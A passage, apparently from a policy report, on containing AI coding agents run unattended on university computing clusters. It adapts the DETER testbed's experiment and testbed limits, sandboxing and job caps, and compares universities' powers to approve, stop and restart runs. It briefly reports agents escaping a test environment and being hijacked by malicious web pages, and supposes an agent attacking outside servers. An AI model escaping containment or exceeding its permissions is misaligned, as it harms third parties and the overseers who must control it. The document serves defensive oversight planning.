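The commission suggested no changes to the department's policies, but it asked for a committee to write a university-wide policy on computer abuse because people now used computers all over the campus. It found that Morris had explored security flaws with "no clear ground rules" and no clear guidance from his mentors. It didn't want scholars to have to build "walls as high as the sky" around their computers, though.

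Meredith mentions no proposal for a place where students could test such programs safely. Such a place might not have helped with Morris, since he told nobody at Cornell what he was doing. But a student who did ask would have needed more than a copy of the policy.

### DETER and its two kinds of limit

USC and the University of California, Berkeley hosted DETER, a testbed that opened in 2004 for research on malware and network attacks. *Current Developments in DETER Cybersecurity Testbed Technology*, by Benzel, Braden and colleagues, describes a facility with about 370 computers that researchers could reserve for their own experiments.

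At first, the DETER testbed handled real malware by isolating everything. Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, in *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed*, explain that staff had to disconnect the testbed from the internet and take a large part in running the experiment. Wroclawski, Mirkovic, Faber and Schwab, in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, instead propose letting some experiments interact with the outside world under limits chosen for each one.

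One containment model combines two kinds of constraint. Experiment (T1) constraints limit what the experiment itself does, and testbed (T2) constraints are limits the facility imposes around it. If the facility's operators know nothing about how an experiment will behave, they have to block almost everything, but they can safely allow more if the experiment has known limits.

Wroclawski and colleagues write the combination of two limits, T1 and T2, as C = T2(T1()). The empty brackets stand for the experiment with no limits. T1 narrows the experiment's behaviour first, and T2 then applies to whatever T1 still allows. C is the combined limit on what the experiment can do to anything outside it.

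For example, a researcher can program a worm to delete itself unless it receives a signal, called a heartbeat, every 30 seconds. This is an experiment constraint. The testbed sends the heartbeat and prevents it from reaching the outside network, which is a testbed constraint. Any copy of the worm that escapes will therefore delete itself within 30 seconds.

A fast worm could still spread a long way in that time, particularly if each new copy starts its own 30-second clock. The researcher adds a second experiment constraint, which lets a copy send only one message after each heartbeat. A copy inside the testbed might use its message to infect an outside machine. But the new copy never receives a heartbeat, so it can't send anything before it dies, and the worm can spread at most one generation beyond the testbed.

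One generation could still include many machines. Suppose 100 copies inside the testbed each send one message outside after every heartbeat. At one heartbeat every 30 seconds, they could infect 12,000 outside machines in an hour. The testbed would also need to limit total outgoing traffic, which Wroclawski and colleagues list among their planned constraints.

Separating the two kinds of limit helps researchers judge how containment will affect their results. A limit of one message per heartbeat may be fine for a study of how a worm chooses its targets, but it would ruin a study of how fast the worm spreads. For the second study, the researcher could instead confine the worm to addresses that don't work on the public internet, which would let it spread at full speed inside the testbed.

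### Reasons to trust a limit on an agent

Wroclawski and colleagues list four grounds for trusting an experiment constraint: belief, correctness by construction, verification and enforcement. Some suit an agent better than others, partly because an agent consists of a model that nobody can fully predict and a harness that is an ordinary program.

Belief means that the researcher expects the experiment to stay within a limit because they understand the experiment or have watched it run before. Wroclawski and colleagues call this "a very weak basis" and would accept belief alone only when the risk is very low. Belief is a stronger basis if the testbed also monitors the experiment.

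A lab that sets a limit in a prompt, such as a maximum of 45 jobs, is trusting the agent to obey it. Arizona's refusal to count prompt safeguards as human oversight is consistent with this.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent at University College Dublin that designed image-recognition models on a shared cluster for about ten weeks, submitting roughly 150 jobs and using 2,400 GPU-hours. Its written instructions prohibited training on the login node and polling the scheduler. During the first phase, the researchers had to amend the instructions to tell the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, and an external signal restarted it when the job left the queue. The agent then had no need to poll the scheduler, but the rule against polling was still only an instruction.

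Correctness by construction means that the method of building a program guarantees the limit. DETER's researchers were exploring a tool that would generate attack code with known restrictions. This approach doesn't work for the model, because its developer trains it on examples and can't identify a part that guarantees a given limit. The approach can work for the harness. If the harness offers neither a command line nor a tool for submitting jobs, the model can't submit a job, whatever text it produces.

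Some systems for running agents on clusters submit only jobs that follow a fixed template. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) points out that these template checks end once the scheduler accepts the job. A template can fix the number of GPUs, but if the job runs code the agent wrote, something else has to restrict that code.

Verification means that someone other than the researcher checks the program, by reading it or with software. Staff could check a small harness this way. They can't read a model's billions of numerical settings in the same way, and testing the model only makes their beliefs about it better informed. An automatic check on the agent's code could catch some forbidden commands, but it would miss others. Cohen learned this from his first virus scanner. He told Zandi that he could always write more viruses, and that any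 scanner would either produce endless false alarms and misses or never finish.

Enforcement is the best way to contain an agent because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. A mechanism outside the experiment imposes limits, for example by wrapping the program or intercepting its requests to the operating system. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents that uses several such mechanisms. Each agent works in a container that hides the cluster's shared file systems. The system caps the agent's memory and gives it low priority, so other users' work gets the processor first. It also disables the command that would let the agent publish its code.

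### Limits for the overnight run

The student's run could use much the same structure as the worm experiment. The agent would work in a sandbox with its own copy of the code and no access to the scheduler. After each edit, a small service outside the sandbox would submit the new code as a job. The computing centre would run this service, so the agent couldn't change it.

The service acts as the heartbeat. Before each job starts, it checks that the time is before 09:00, fewer than 45 jobs have started and nobody has asked for a stop. If so, it renews the agent's permission for one job of up to 30 minutes. Otherwise, no more jobs start.

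| | Experiment constraint (T1) | Testbed constraint (T2) | Most that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | One cycle per job, normally 20 minutes | Scheduler ends each job after 30 minutes; no job starts after 09:00 | Two GPU-hours over plan |
| Submissions | One job at a time, 45 in total | Service keeps the count and rejects the rest | No extra jobs |
| Network | Jobs need no network; harness contacts only the model provider | Firewall blocks every other address | Data in the sandbox can reach the provider |
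| Files | Agent edits its own copy of the code | Sandbox hides group storage | Agent ruins its own copy |

The planned run uses 60 GPU-hours. If the only limits were 45 jobs and 30 minutes per job, the worst case would be 45 × 0.5 hours × 4 GPUs, or 90 GPU-hours, and the run would continue until 16:30 even with no waiting between jobs. But no new jobs can start after 09:00. The last job could start just before then and end by 09:30, so the run could use its four GPUs for at most 15.5 hours, or 62 GPU-hours, which is two more than planned. If a labmate asked for a stop at 03:00, the job already running could use at most two more GPU-hours.

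This calculation holds only if the service checks the time when a job starts. Otherwise, a job queued at 08:50 might start at noon. The service also has to enforce the limit of one job at a time, or the agent could submit all 45 jobs together and occupy 180 GPUs for half an hour.

The 30-minute limit should come from measurement. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of agents on 50 physics problems, based its limits on how long successful solutions had taken, with extra time for exploration and failed attempts. The student could time a few cycles during the first hour and set the limit the same way.

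If the student installs all the software beforehand, the network list needs to include only the model provider. That connection still needs care because it sends the provider whatever the agent reads. If the provider offers web search through the same connection, the student would have to turn search off separately, since the firewall would allow it as traffic to a permitted address.

These limits don't control spending on the model. An agent that never finished a cycle could still exchange messages with the model all night. So the key would still need a spending cap, and the centre should close the sandbox at 09:30 along with the last job.

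Because staff run the service and the firewall themselves, this arrangement answers the practical defence of Arizona's ban, which is that staff can't tell whether a researcher's sandbox is closed. The arrangement could also allow research on agents that might misbehave. A team studying how often agents exceed their permissions could give the agent a full command line and unlimited attempts, but use a locally hosted model on a separate machine with no outside connection. The team's experiment constraints would be much weaker than the student's, so its testbed constraints would have to be stricter.

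### How DETER approved risky experiments

Anyone who wanted to run malware on DETER, or connect an experiment directly to the internet, needed staff approval before the system would create the experiment. According to DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support*, a help page that the testbed has since marked as out of date, the researcher sent staff a description of the experiment and its risk, and might have to answer a few emails before they agreed. Ostrenga and colleagues add that an executive committee reviewed all applications for experiments.

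The researcher then completed a web form, stating whether the malware could spread by itself and which outside addresses and ports the experiment needed. Software used the answers to set up the containment. All outside traffic passed through a separate machine with a firewall, which allowed only the listed connections and logged any others. DETERLab never gave an experiment unlimited internet access, and researchers had no administrator rights on the firewall machine.

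A computing centre could use a similar form for agents. The log would be especially useful because it would record near misses, such as a connection blocked at 02:00, that the student might otherwise never notice or report.

DETER put only part of the T1/T2 model into practice, at least initially. In the prototype that Benzel and colleagues describe, researchers could specify six of the seven planned experiment constraints, all except the one for malware that shuts itself down, as in the heartbeat example. Two of the five testbed constraints worked: a separate network for each experiment and special machines for outside connections. The help page also describes a working firewall, so staff presumably added that later. Monitoring software was supposed to respond to violations by emailing the user and staff or, in serious cases, ending the experiment.

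Ostrenga and colleagues also sorted malware into four classes, loosely based on the biosafety levels for infectious agents. Their plan fully supported only the two lowest classes, which antivirus software could recognise. The highest class, unknown malware, would need complete isolation. An ordinary coding agent is far less dangerous, but it too produces code that no scanner has seen before. Containment for agents therefore can't rely mainly on recognising bad code.

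### DETER's successor and agent research

DETER is now part of SPHERE, a larger testbed that USC, Northeastern University and the University of Utah are building with money from the US National Science Foundation. DETER served 1,042 researchers and more than 20,000 students over about 20 years, according to *SPHERE*, a presentation on the project (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026). This suggests that universities can share a facility for risky experiments instead of each building their own.

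The SPHERE testbed can probably support some agent research already. In a poster, Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues (2026) say it offers isolated environments for adversarial and privacy-sensitive AI experiments that are hard to run on shared clusters. The available security policies range from full isolation to policies for risky malware experiments. The poster doesn't describe a separate procedure for code-executing agents, so a team would presumably have to discuss its plans with SPHERE's staff.

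However, SPHERE has just ten servers with GPUs, and in March 2026 it was still open only to test users, including about 130 researchers. It might support a few studies of how agents misbehave, but it couldn't replace a university cluster for routine overnight runs.

Researchers also shouldn't assume that SPHERE will isolate an agent automatically. Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski (2025), who tried out their risk assessment method, *CISAF*, on SPHERE, note that its experiment machines "can freely reach the Internet". DETER's machines had no direct Internet connection. A team with a risky agent should therefore request isolation and test it before the run.

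Liang and colleagues rank five losses that SPHERE should avoid, from a leak of experimental data to misuse of the testbed, such as using it to attack others. Misuse comes last because it doesn't directly threaten SPHERE's purpose of supporting research. This order makes sense for a research facility, but a company whose server came under attack would rank the losses differently. A university that sends agent experiments to an outside testbed should agree on limits that protect third parties, even when the testbed has other priorities.

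### Cost and scarce expertise

Designing containment for each experiment takes time. DETERLab called its own process "a heavyweight mechanism" and asked researchers to try simpler methods first. Demand is also much greater for agents than for live malware. In the Harvard study, about 314 people ran coding agents. If each needed only one two-hour consultation, staff would spend about 628 hours consulting, or nearly 16 working weeks for one person.

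Wroclawski and colleagues tried to reduce this work with constraint sets, which are ready-made combinations of experiment and testbed constraints. A centre could offer the overnight limits as one set. The next student would choose it from a menu and change only the number of jobs and the finishing time. Staff would design new containment only for unusual experiments, such as those that need open web access or study hacking. Most of the work would be building and maintaining the first few sets.

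Even that may be difficult for a small centre. Liang and colleagues explain that research facilities often have small, temporary grants, which limit the number and expertise of their technical staff. SPHERE entered the last of its four funded years in October 2026. A centre without anyone who understands containers, schedulers and agents might do better to copy another centre's set than design its own.

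AI could help with the reviews, but it can also create work. Liang and colleagues had a language model look for weaknesses in SPHERE, and one of the researchers then checked its findings. The reviewer disagreed with 124 of the 226 entries the model had marked as exposed, but with only 5 of the 222 it had marked as protected. So the model raised many false alarms but seldom overlooked a problem among the attack methods it considered. Newer models may well do better, but somebody at the centre still has to know enough to tell when the model is wrong.

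### Lost realism

Containment can also make an experiment less useful. Wroclawski and colleagues complain that a fully contained experiment is hard to set up, observe and control. If an agent has no web access, researchers can't test whether it would obey a malicious instruction on a real website. They can build imitation websites inside the testbed, much as DETER's users could replace real malware with a synthetic worm, but the results then depend partly on how closely the imitations resemble real websites.

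The student's project might also lose something without open web access. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found few improvements after its early successes, then recovered around the time they let it search the scientific literature. They changed several other things at the same time, so the literature may not have been the cause. Still, the student could reasonably want the agent to read papers. The student could download a collection beforehand, or the centre could provide a searchable copy that the agent can read but not change. Either would be safer than open web access, though the agent would miss any paper that nobody thought to include.

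Some limits barely hinder the student's work. A job that reaches 30 minutes has probably stalled, and the agent has no good reason to touch a labmate's files. The time limit does prevent the agent from testing changes that need longer training. If those matter, the student can ask for fewer, longer jobs. Fifteen jobs of up to an hour would still use no more than 60 GPU-hours.

### Imperfect isolation

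No set of limits is completely reliable, which is a good reason to use several independent ones. Benzel and colleagues warn that hidden connections, equipment failures and design mistakes can defeat containment, and OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a permitted service. If the firewall failed during the overnight run, the agent might reach an outside server, but it would still have no access to group storage and could start no more than 45 jobs.

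DETER's record is fairly encouraging. According to Ostrenga and colleagues, the testbed had lost isolation only when people made experimental changes to its control software, for example to add features. But they wrote this before DETER began running real malware regularly, so it is little evidence of how the containment would have coped with a determined attack. Given how isolation was lost, a centre could postpone changes to its firewall and submission service while risky runs are in progress, then test the limits again after each change. SPHERE reports that outside specialists from Trusted CI, a national centre for research cybersecurity, spent a week with its staff in February 2026 comparing its protections with a standard list and identifying gaps.

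Agents also undermine one of DETER's assumptions. Ostrenga and colleagues assumed that malware might be hostile but that the people running it would at worst make mistakes. An agent that edits code, chooses experiments and submits jobs does much of the experimenter's work, and a malicious web page could hijack it while it does so. The student might even ask the agent to fill in the containment form or write the firewall rules, because it is good at such tasks. A person should check anything it writes before the run starts, and the agent should have no access to the working firewall, the job count or the stop control.

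## Who can approve, stop and answer for an agent run

A containment form or a stop button is useful only if somebody has the authority to insist on it. Universities spread that authority across several offices, and no single official is likely to have all of it. Five powers matter for the student's overnight run:

- making a rule, such as a 30-minute limit on every job an agent submits;
- approving a run, which means agreeing that this student may start this agent tonight;
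- stopping a run, whether or not its owner agrees;
- accepting the remaining risk, which means that a named official records what could still go wrong and lets the run proceed anyway;
- allowing a restart after somebody has stopped the run.

Approving a run and accepting its risk are separate decisions that people easily confuse. The student's supervisor can approve the run because the experiment justifies using four GPUs overnight. That doesn't entitle the supervisor to accept, on the university's behalf, the risk that the agent will attack a company's server.

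Three policies show how differently universities assign these powers. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2015, revised 12 January 2026) covers laboratory hazards. The University of Kentucky's *Information Technology Resources, Information Security and Privacy* (2026) is a draft regulation on computing. The University of California's *Electronic Information Security* (2019), known as IS-3, sets security rules for all its campuses. Only the Kentucky draft mentions artificial intelligence, and none of the three includes a procedure for agent runs.

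| Power | University of Michigan, laboratory safety | University of Kentucky, draft on computing | University of California, information security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a rule | Safety office, with the backing of four senior officials | Chief information officer, under authority from the president | A systemwide committee for policy; working groups for standards, after consulting faculty |
| Approve a run | Chair must ensure approval of new processes; approver not stated | Chief information officer authorises computing systems; individual runs not stated | Researcher follows an approved plan or assesses the risk; individual runs not stated |
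| Stop a run | Any faculty or staff member, if the danger is immediate | Chief information officer may limit use that harms other people's work | Account suspension for serious violations, under a separate policy |
| Accept the remaining risk | Not stated | Not stated | For exceptions, the chief information security officer and a unit head with enough authority |
| Allow a restart | Laboratory director, unit safety committee and safety office | Not stated | Not stated; incidents follow each campus's response plan |

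### Stopping and restarting work at Michigan

Michigan's safety office issues its policy together with the provost (the chief academic officer), the chief financial officer, the vice president for research and the head of medical affairs. The policy requires faculty and staff to stop any activity that puts people, infrastructure, the public or the environment in immediate danger. Students have a narrower duty to suspend their own work if they believe it could cause harm. On a strict reading, a student who notices someone else's dangerous experiment would have to find a faculty or staff member to stop it.

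Whoever stops the work must immediately report the stoppage to the laboratory director, the department chair, the safety office and the unit safety committee, which serves a department, school or college. Work may resume only when the director, the committee and the safety office have all verified that suitable controls are in place. UCLA lacked an effective check of this kind before its fatal laboratory fire in 2008.

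When a laboratory seriously or repeatedly breaks safety rules, Michigan also lets a department chair, or a safety lead appointed by the dean, halt the laboratory or a whole research programme until it resolves the problem. If people disagree about how serious the matter is or whether work has to stop, the assistant vice president who heads the safety office makes the final decision. The same official can order an immediate stop when a hazard could soon cause death, serious injury or significant harm to the environment or infrastructure.

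The policy is less clear about disagreements over a restart. If the laboratory director and the safety office are satisfied with a repair but the unit committee is not, no rule determines whose view prevails. The assistant vice president's final authority over the "need to stop work" could arguably cover this case too.

The researcher who leads the work is accountable for its safety and can't delegate that accountability. The researcher must name a proxy for any long absence, and the proxy can't be a student. If an outside agency imposes a fine because a laboratory ignored established precautions, the unit responsible for the research pays it. A similar rule for agents would make a supervisor answerable for a student's overnight run even if the student had never mentioned it. Supervisors would then have a good reason to ask what their students leave running.

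Approval is the vaguest part of Michigan's policy. Chairs must ensure that someone evaluates and approves new research processes before they begin, but the policy doesn't specify how different a process must be to count as new. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that rewrites its own experiment every 20 minutes would need approval for each version.

### Safety offices at three other universities

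Virginia Tech's *Environmental Health and Safety Policy* (2001), last revised in October 2025, lets the executive director of the safety office immediately suspend an activity that endangers people, property or the environment, or that significantly or repeatedly breaks the policy. Work resumes only with the director's approval. Because one person makes both decisions, researchers always know whom to ask, but the policy has no procedure for appealing a decision they think is mistaken.

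Stony Brook University's *Environmental Health & Safety Policy* (2025) gives its safety office a similar power over immediate hazards to "life, health or property". The policy doesn't specify who may lift an order or settle a dispute about it.

Stanford University's *Health and Safety*, the current chapter of its research handbook, sets out the fullest procedure for disputes. The head of the safety office can shut down any university activity that poses a clear and imminent danger to health or safety, and the relevant dean, director or vice president and the provost must be told immediately. A disputed order stands until the provost or the dean of research lifts it in writing. The head of safety can then appeal to the president, and the shutdown continues until the president decides otherwise.

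The safety office makes the final decision on stopping work at Michigan, but academic leaders at Stanford University can overrule their safety office, either because the danger has passed or "for other reasons". The second ground comes close to risk acceptance, since a provost could use it to let work resume while some danger remained.

Stanford's rule that work stays stopped during a dispute would also suit agents. Pausing a student's run for a day wastes a night of experiments, but if the agent deletes a labmate's dataset, the data may be gone for good. Long runs should save their progress regularly, because a mistaken stop could otherwise erase weeks of computing.

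### Whether "infrastructure" or "property" could cover a cluster

The safety offices' powers depend on wording that was probably written with physical hazards in mind. The readings below are interpretations, and no university appears to have ruled on them.

| Wording | Cluster that an agent crashes | Dataset that an agent deletes | Outside server that an agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Infrastructure" and "the public" (University of Michigan) | Possible | Unlikely | Possible if people are in danger |
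| "Property" (Virginia Tech and Stony Brook University) | Likely if the hardware is at risk, doubtful otherwise | Possible | Possible |
| "Health or safety" (Stanford University) | Only if somebody is in danger | Only if somebody is in danger | Only if somebody is in danger |

Michigan's policy covers potentially hazardous materials and equipment in laboratories, workshops and studios. When it describes facility managers' duties, it mentions infrastructure alongside maintenance, repair and renovation, which suggests that the word means buildings and their services, though most researchers would also apply it to a cluster. A safety officer who relied on that word to stop the student's agent for overloading shared storage would be reading it too broadly.

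"Property" is a better fit. Virginia Tech's policy applies to all university activities, and neither it nor Stony Brook's policy limits property to things the university owns, so a company's server could count. The cluster's hardware certainly counts, but a login node that has only slowed down is undamaged. It is less clear whether a dataset is property, because neither policy defines the term. Stony Brook's safety programmes cover fire, radiation, hazardous waste and similar dangers, but not computing, which makes a broad reading of "property" less natural.

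Stanford's wording would reach an agent that controlled a laboratory robot or interfered with hospital equipment, but hardly one that only damaged files.

A safety office could probably defend a single emergency stop that saved a cluster from serious damage. But it would be unwise for a university to base all its agent oversight on one ambiguous noun, especially when it could simply add "data and computing services" to the list of things the office protects.

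### Delegation from the president at Kentucky

Computing offices usually have a more direct claim to authority over agents. Kentucky's draft, dated 30 October 2026, sets out the chain. The president delegates authority through the executive vice president for finance and administration to the chief information officer, who may then:

- write policies on new technologies, including AI, and on how AI systems get access to the university's computers;
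- approve purchases of hardware, software and cloud services;
- authorise any computing system that people use for university activity;
- investigate improper use and limit a user whose actions harm other people's work.

Under these powers, the chief information officer could, for example, require researchers to register every unattended agent, but the draft contains no such rule.

The University of Kentucky's draft is also not in force. According to the university's *DRAFT ARs for Review* (2026), comments were open until 30 November, and the university will revise the text and post it for another review. The draft would ban using university technology for political activity or for posting to outside social media. Whitford (2026), in *Kentucky Tech Policy Aims to Restrict Political Activity*, reported complaints that the draft was too restrictive, violated privacy and could interfere with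 professors' work. A spokesperson replied that it was very similar to the existing policy.

Opposition then spread beyond the campus. The American Civil Liberties Union of Kentucky opposed the draft, according to West Kentucky Star's *ACLU of Kentucky argues UK campus tech rule would block free speech*, where "UK" means the university. On 4 December, Czar (2026) reported in *Governor Beshear calls proposed UK tech policy unconstitutional, raises free speech concerns* that the state's governor had also criticized it. These objections have little to do with agents, but they could delay the AI powers along with the rest of the draft. A university that wants to regulate agents quickly would do better to put those rules in a separate document.

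An older University of Kentucky regulation, *Security of Information Technology Resources* (2018), defines emergency powers more precisely. It lets the chief information security officer restrict services without consulting anyone if a threat is immediate and serious, but permanent restrictions require consultation. Both kinds of restriction can be used to protect threatened systems outside the university, a purpose that none of the four safety policies mentions.

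Cutting a particular machine off from the network is harder. The regulation sets three conditions:

- there are reasonable signs that somebody has compromised the machine;
- activity on it is causing damage, will do so or poses a significant risk of doing so;
- the staff responsible for it can't be reached, or can't or won't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

Suppose the student's agent attacks a company's server at 02:00, and nobody has hijacked it. The second condition is met, and at that hour the third probably is too. The first, that the machine is compromised, is doubtful because the machine is doing what its authorised user's program tells it to do. The security officer could still block the attack under the power to restrict services. But a rule for agents should drop the requirement for a compromised machine, since an agent can do harm without one.

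Under the 2018 regulation, isolation ends when the risk is acceptable or when the disruption from isolation approaches or exceeds the risk. The unit and the security officer decide this together, and the regulation has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. The new draft doesn't list the regulations it would replace, so it is unclear whether these powers would remain.

The draft would also change who can inspect an agent's work. The University of Kentucky's *Administrative Regulation 10:1* (2026) lists legitimate reasons for opening another person's files, such as protecting the university's systems or meeting a legal obligation. The draft would let the university examine the contents of any university-owned computer at any time and for any reason. This would make it easier to find out what an agent did overnight, but the existing list seems sufficient for that.

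### Risk acceptance under IS-3

California's IS-3 policy has the clearest rule on who may accept a risk. Under it, riskier decisions need a more senior person. A unit head is normally a dean, a vice chancellor or someone of similar rank who controls a budget, but a department chair or even a principal investigator may sometimes fill the role.

A unit that can't meet a security requirement applies for an exception. It explains why it needs one, for how long, and how substitute safeguards would reduce the risk. The chief information security officer and a unit head whose authority matches the risk must both approve the exception. UC Santa Cruz's *Guide*, updated in June 2025, describes the unit head's role as risk acceptance.

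The principle in IS-3 suggests a rough scale for agent runs, although IS-3 doesn't rank them itself. The student's supervisor might accept the risk of a sandboxed agent that can only ruin its own copy of the code. If the agent could write to storage shared by several laboratories, the chair or dean should decide, much as a dean decides on exceptions to Helsinki's OpenClaw ban. An agent with open web access and hacking skills could harm people outside the university, so somebody responsible for the whole campus should decide.

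The security officer can approve a standard plan in advance for a common type of case. A campus could do this for the limits on the overnight run.

Each campus also has a cyber-risk responsible executive, who makes decisions about overall campus risk and approves the exception process. If an incident results from a unit's significant failure to follow IS-3, the unit may have to pay some or all of the university's direct costs, including investigation, litigation and fines. This gives a dean a financial reason to read exception requests carefully. The rule doesn't guarantee payment to outside victims, although litigation costs would presumably include some of their claims.

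The University of California's IS-3 policy covers the doctoral student because its definition of the workforce includes students who perform or support research. It excludes most other students. The text dates from October 2019, and the university's *Policies, Standards, and Guidelines* page still lists it.

UC Merced admits that few of its IT systems fully comply with IS-3, though many have protection that suits their level of risk. If campuses handled every shortfall through an exception, unit heads would have so many to sign that a request for an agent could easily get little attention.

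### Clemson's power to disconnect

Clemson University's *Authority and Responsibility* (2007) delegates authority directly from the president to the vice provost for computing, who can disconnect any device or disable any account that seems to be involved in compromising the university's security. The vice provost must consult the department first, unless the situation is critical and nobody there can be reached quickly. The restriction lasts until somebody demonstrates that the device or account is no longer a threat, but the document doesn't specify who decides whether they have done so.

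The vice provost can also stop the development or deployment of software if a risk assessment finds that a threat to the software would compromise security. Unusually, this power applies before any harm occurs. A computing office with such a power could hold back the student's agent at 17:00 instead of having to search for it at 03:00. Only the president can approve an exception to the policy, in writing and in advance.

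Clemson last revised this text in December 2008, so it may no longer describe who holds the power. *Clemson IT policies and procedures updated* (Real, 2022) lists several policies that the university had replaced, but not this delegation. But a newer Clemson glossary assigns responsibility for securing IT to the chief information security officer. Clemson's *CCIT Network Security Policy*, reviewed in October 2024, allows access to be suspended when staff see suspicious activity or believe that systems are at risk, but it doesn't name the official who decides. The power to cut off access is therefore current, but it is uncertain whether the vice provost still holds it. A university should settle who holds this power before a technician has to call for a decision overnight.

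### When the security office objects

Suppose it is 17:00 and the student wants to start the agent in an hour. The supervisor has approved the run and the cluster's rules permit it, but the security office objects because the agent will have open web access.

If the supervisor and the computing centre approve a run but the security office objects, the approvals don't override the objection. The supervisor has agreed that the experiment is worth doing, and the computing centre has agreed to let it run on the cluster, but neither can normally waive a university security rule. The objection is binding only if the run would break a rule or an emergency power applies.

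Under IS-3, if open web access would break a required control, the run needs an exception and the supervisor can't proceed without the security officer's approval. Otherwise, the exception process gives the officer no veto. Campuses must have a procedure for escalating risks above the university's limits, so a serious disagreement would probably reach the cyber-risk executive.

Under Kentucky's 2018 regulation, the security officer would have weak grounds to intervene at 17:00, because a planned experiment is hardly an immediate and serious threat. Under the new draft, the chief information officer could settle the matter by writing a policy on web access for agents. The supervisor could complain to the finance vice president and then to the president, who grants the authority, but the draft provides no formal appeal process.

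At Clemson, if the 2008 delegation still applies, the vice provost could stop the agent after a risk assessment, which would probably take more than an hour. Michigan's head of safety makes the final decision only in disputes about research and academic safety, so that rule probably wouldn't help.

Changing the run is often quicker than establishing who outranks whom. If the computing centre's firewall lets the agent reach only the model provider, the main objection no longer applies and the student can start at 18:00. The offices can discuss web access the following week. If the student insists on open access, the run should wait, because the project would lose 45 cycles from a day's delay and nobody else would lose anything.

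The order changes if someone objects at 02:00, while the agent is running. Whoever has stop-work authority should stop the run first, and the supervisor can dispute the decision in the morning.

### The same run on a commercial cloud

If the student rents four GPUs from a cloud company, the computing centre loses most of its say in the decision, because its scheduler doesn't control the jobs and its staff can't kill them. Whoever controls the cloud account can stop the run. That may be someone in central IT if the university manages the account, but it is only the student and the company if the account is on the student's own credit card.

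Security staff can't reliably stop an agent in the cloud by blocking the student's laptop from the campus network. The agent keeps running, and the student may no longer be able to monitor it. Disabling the student's university account helps only if the student used it to sign in to the cloud service, and even then a job that is already running may continue. The emergency instructions for a cloud run should therefore name someone who can shut down the rented machines.

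The security office may still have authority over the data and the purchase. IS-3 applies to the university's information wherever people store or process it, including in the cloud, and staff must report any cloud service they use for that information if the university doesn't provide it. Risk assessments under IS-3 must include cloud services for data above the lowest of its four protection levels. The student's public training text would probably fall in the lowest level. Kentucky's draft would require the purchase to follow the chief information officer's approval process. In the 17:00 dispute, the security office could therefore object to the contract or the data, but it would have fewer ways to enforce an objection to the agent's behaviour.

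### The vice president for research, the provost and the faculty

The vice president for research is better placed than security and computing officials to judge how much a particular experiment matters. Kentucky's draft makes the vice president and the chief information officer jointly responsible for complying with export controls, which are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries or people. The chief information officer leads on securing the systems, and the vice president leads on the research activities. The draft gives the vice president no comparable role in rules for AI. A university could divide agent oversight the way the draft divides export controls, with the chief information officer setting technical limits and the vice president deciding which experiments justify a greater risk.

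The provost matters most when offices disagree, because the position carries authority over deans and academic programmes. Stanford gives the provost this role in safety shutdowns. Clemson's 2008 text delegated authority over computing to a vice provost, whereas Kentucky's draft delegates it through the finance vice president. A Kentucky professor who challenged a decision about an agent might therefore get as far as the president without dealing with anyone whose main job is academic.

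Faculty bodies mostly influence how rules are made. At the University of California, the Academic Senate or a faculty computing committee can appoint a member to the groups that write security standards, and faculty review a standard before it takes effect. In an emergency, the system's IT leadership council can issue an interim standard and consult afterwards. This emergency process would suit agents well, because a new product could create a risk before a committee can meet.

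Faculty have a weaker role at the University of Kentucky. Its *Information Technology Governance* (2019) describes a council of faculty, staff and students that reviews IT policies and advises the chief information officer. The faculty senate's council must nominate at least two professors for each faculty vacancy, and the chief information officer chooses among them.

Kentucky also involved faculty in its wider revision of the rules. An interim regulation from the University of Kentucky (2024) records that the trustees told the president to consult the campus, and each of the five original workgroups included a faculty senate representative. The computing draft still drew strong criticism within about two weeks. The university evidently did not learn from these representatives how most professors would react, so a draft rule on agents should go to the people who run them before the whole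 campus.

### A joint committee or a lead office

A university could give these powers to one committee that includes researchers and staff from the safety office, the computing centre and the security office. Universities already give committees similar powers over other risky research. At Virginia Tech, the radiation safety committee approves or rejects research plans and can shut down work, and the animal research committee can suspend projects. Researchers may accept a refusal more readily from fellow scientists than from an administrator, and students would have one body to ask instead of three.

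A committee could also weigh harms that a single office might overlook. A security officer might worry about a leaked key but not about the GPUs a stalled agent is holding, and a computing manager might worry only about the GPUs. Someone on the committee could raise the risk to a company whose server the agent might attack, since the company will have no representative there.

A committee would be slow. Kentucky's IT council has to meet only once each autumn and spring semester. Even a committee that met monthly would have about 26 plans on every agenda if each of the 314 or so agent users in the Harvard study submitted one a year, and no committee could convene at 02:00 to deal with a run. A committee for agents would also have only the authority that the university chose to give it, whereas federal or state rules require several of Virginia Tech's research committees, including those for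 radiation and human participants.

The alternative is a lead office. Its main advantage is that everybody knows whom to call. Its staff can build experience, keep one set of records and act at night. A lead office also fits how presidents already delegate authority, so a university could set one up with a short written order. If something goes wrong, the office can't shift responsibility to a committee.

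A lead office would tend to favour its own concerns. If it also wrote the rules, approved the runs and heard the appeals, researchers could not appeal its mistakes to anyone else. Under IS-3, managers should keep the people who request, approve and carry out an action independent of one another where feasible. The same caution should apply when the office that stops a run also decides whether it may restart.

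On balance, a lead office is better for stopping runs and giving routine approvals, while a committee is better for writing rules and judging unusual experiments. Michigan divides laboratory safety in a broadly similar way, with a safety office that can act at once and a committee that monitors the units and takes unresolved problems to senior administrators. The computing centre is the natural lead for runs on the shared cluster because its staff can see the jobs and end them. The security office is the better choice when the agent runs in a commercial cloud or threatens outside systems. The president would need to put that division in writing and name one person, perhaps the provost, to decide which office is responsible when both claim a run or neither does.

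## Whether the rules reach agent runs and human approval works

The student could run the same 45 cycles on a laboratory server, a personal laptop, a rented cloud machine or a collaborator's computer instead of the cluster, and the computing centre's rules might not apply there. Many of the rules also depend on a person reading the agent's requests before approving them, which is hard to keep up all night.

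### The same run in five places

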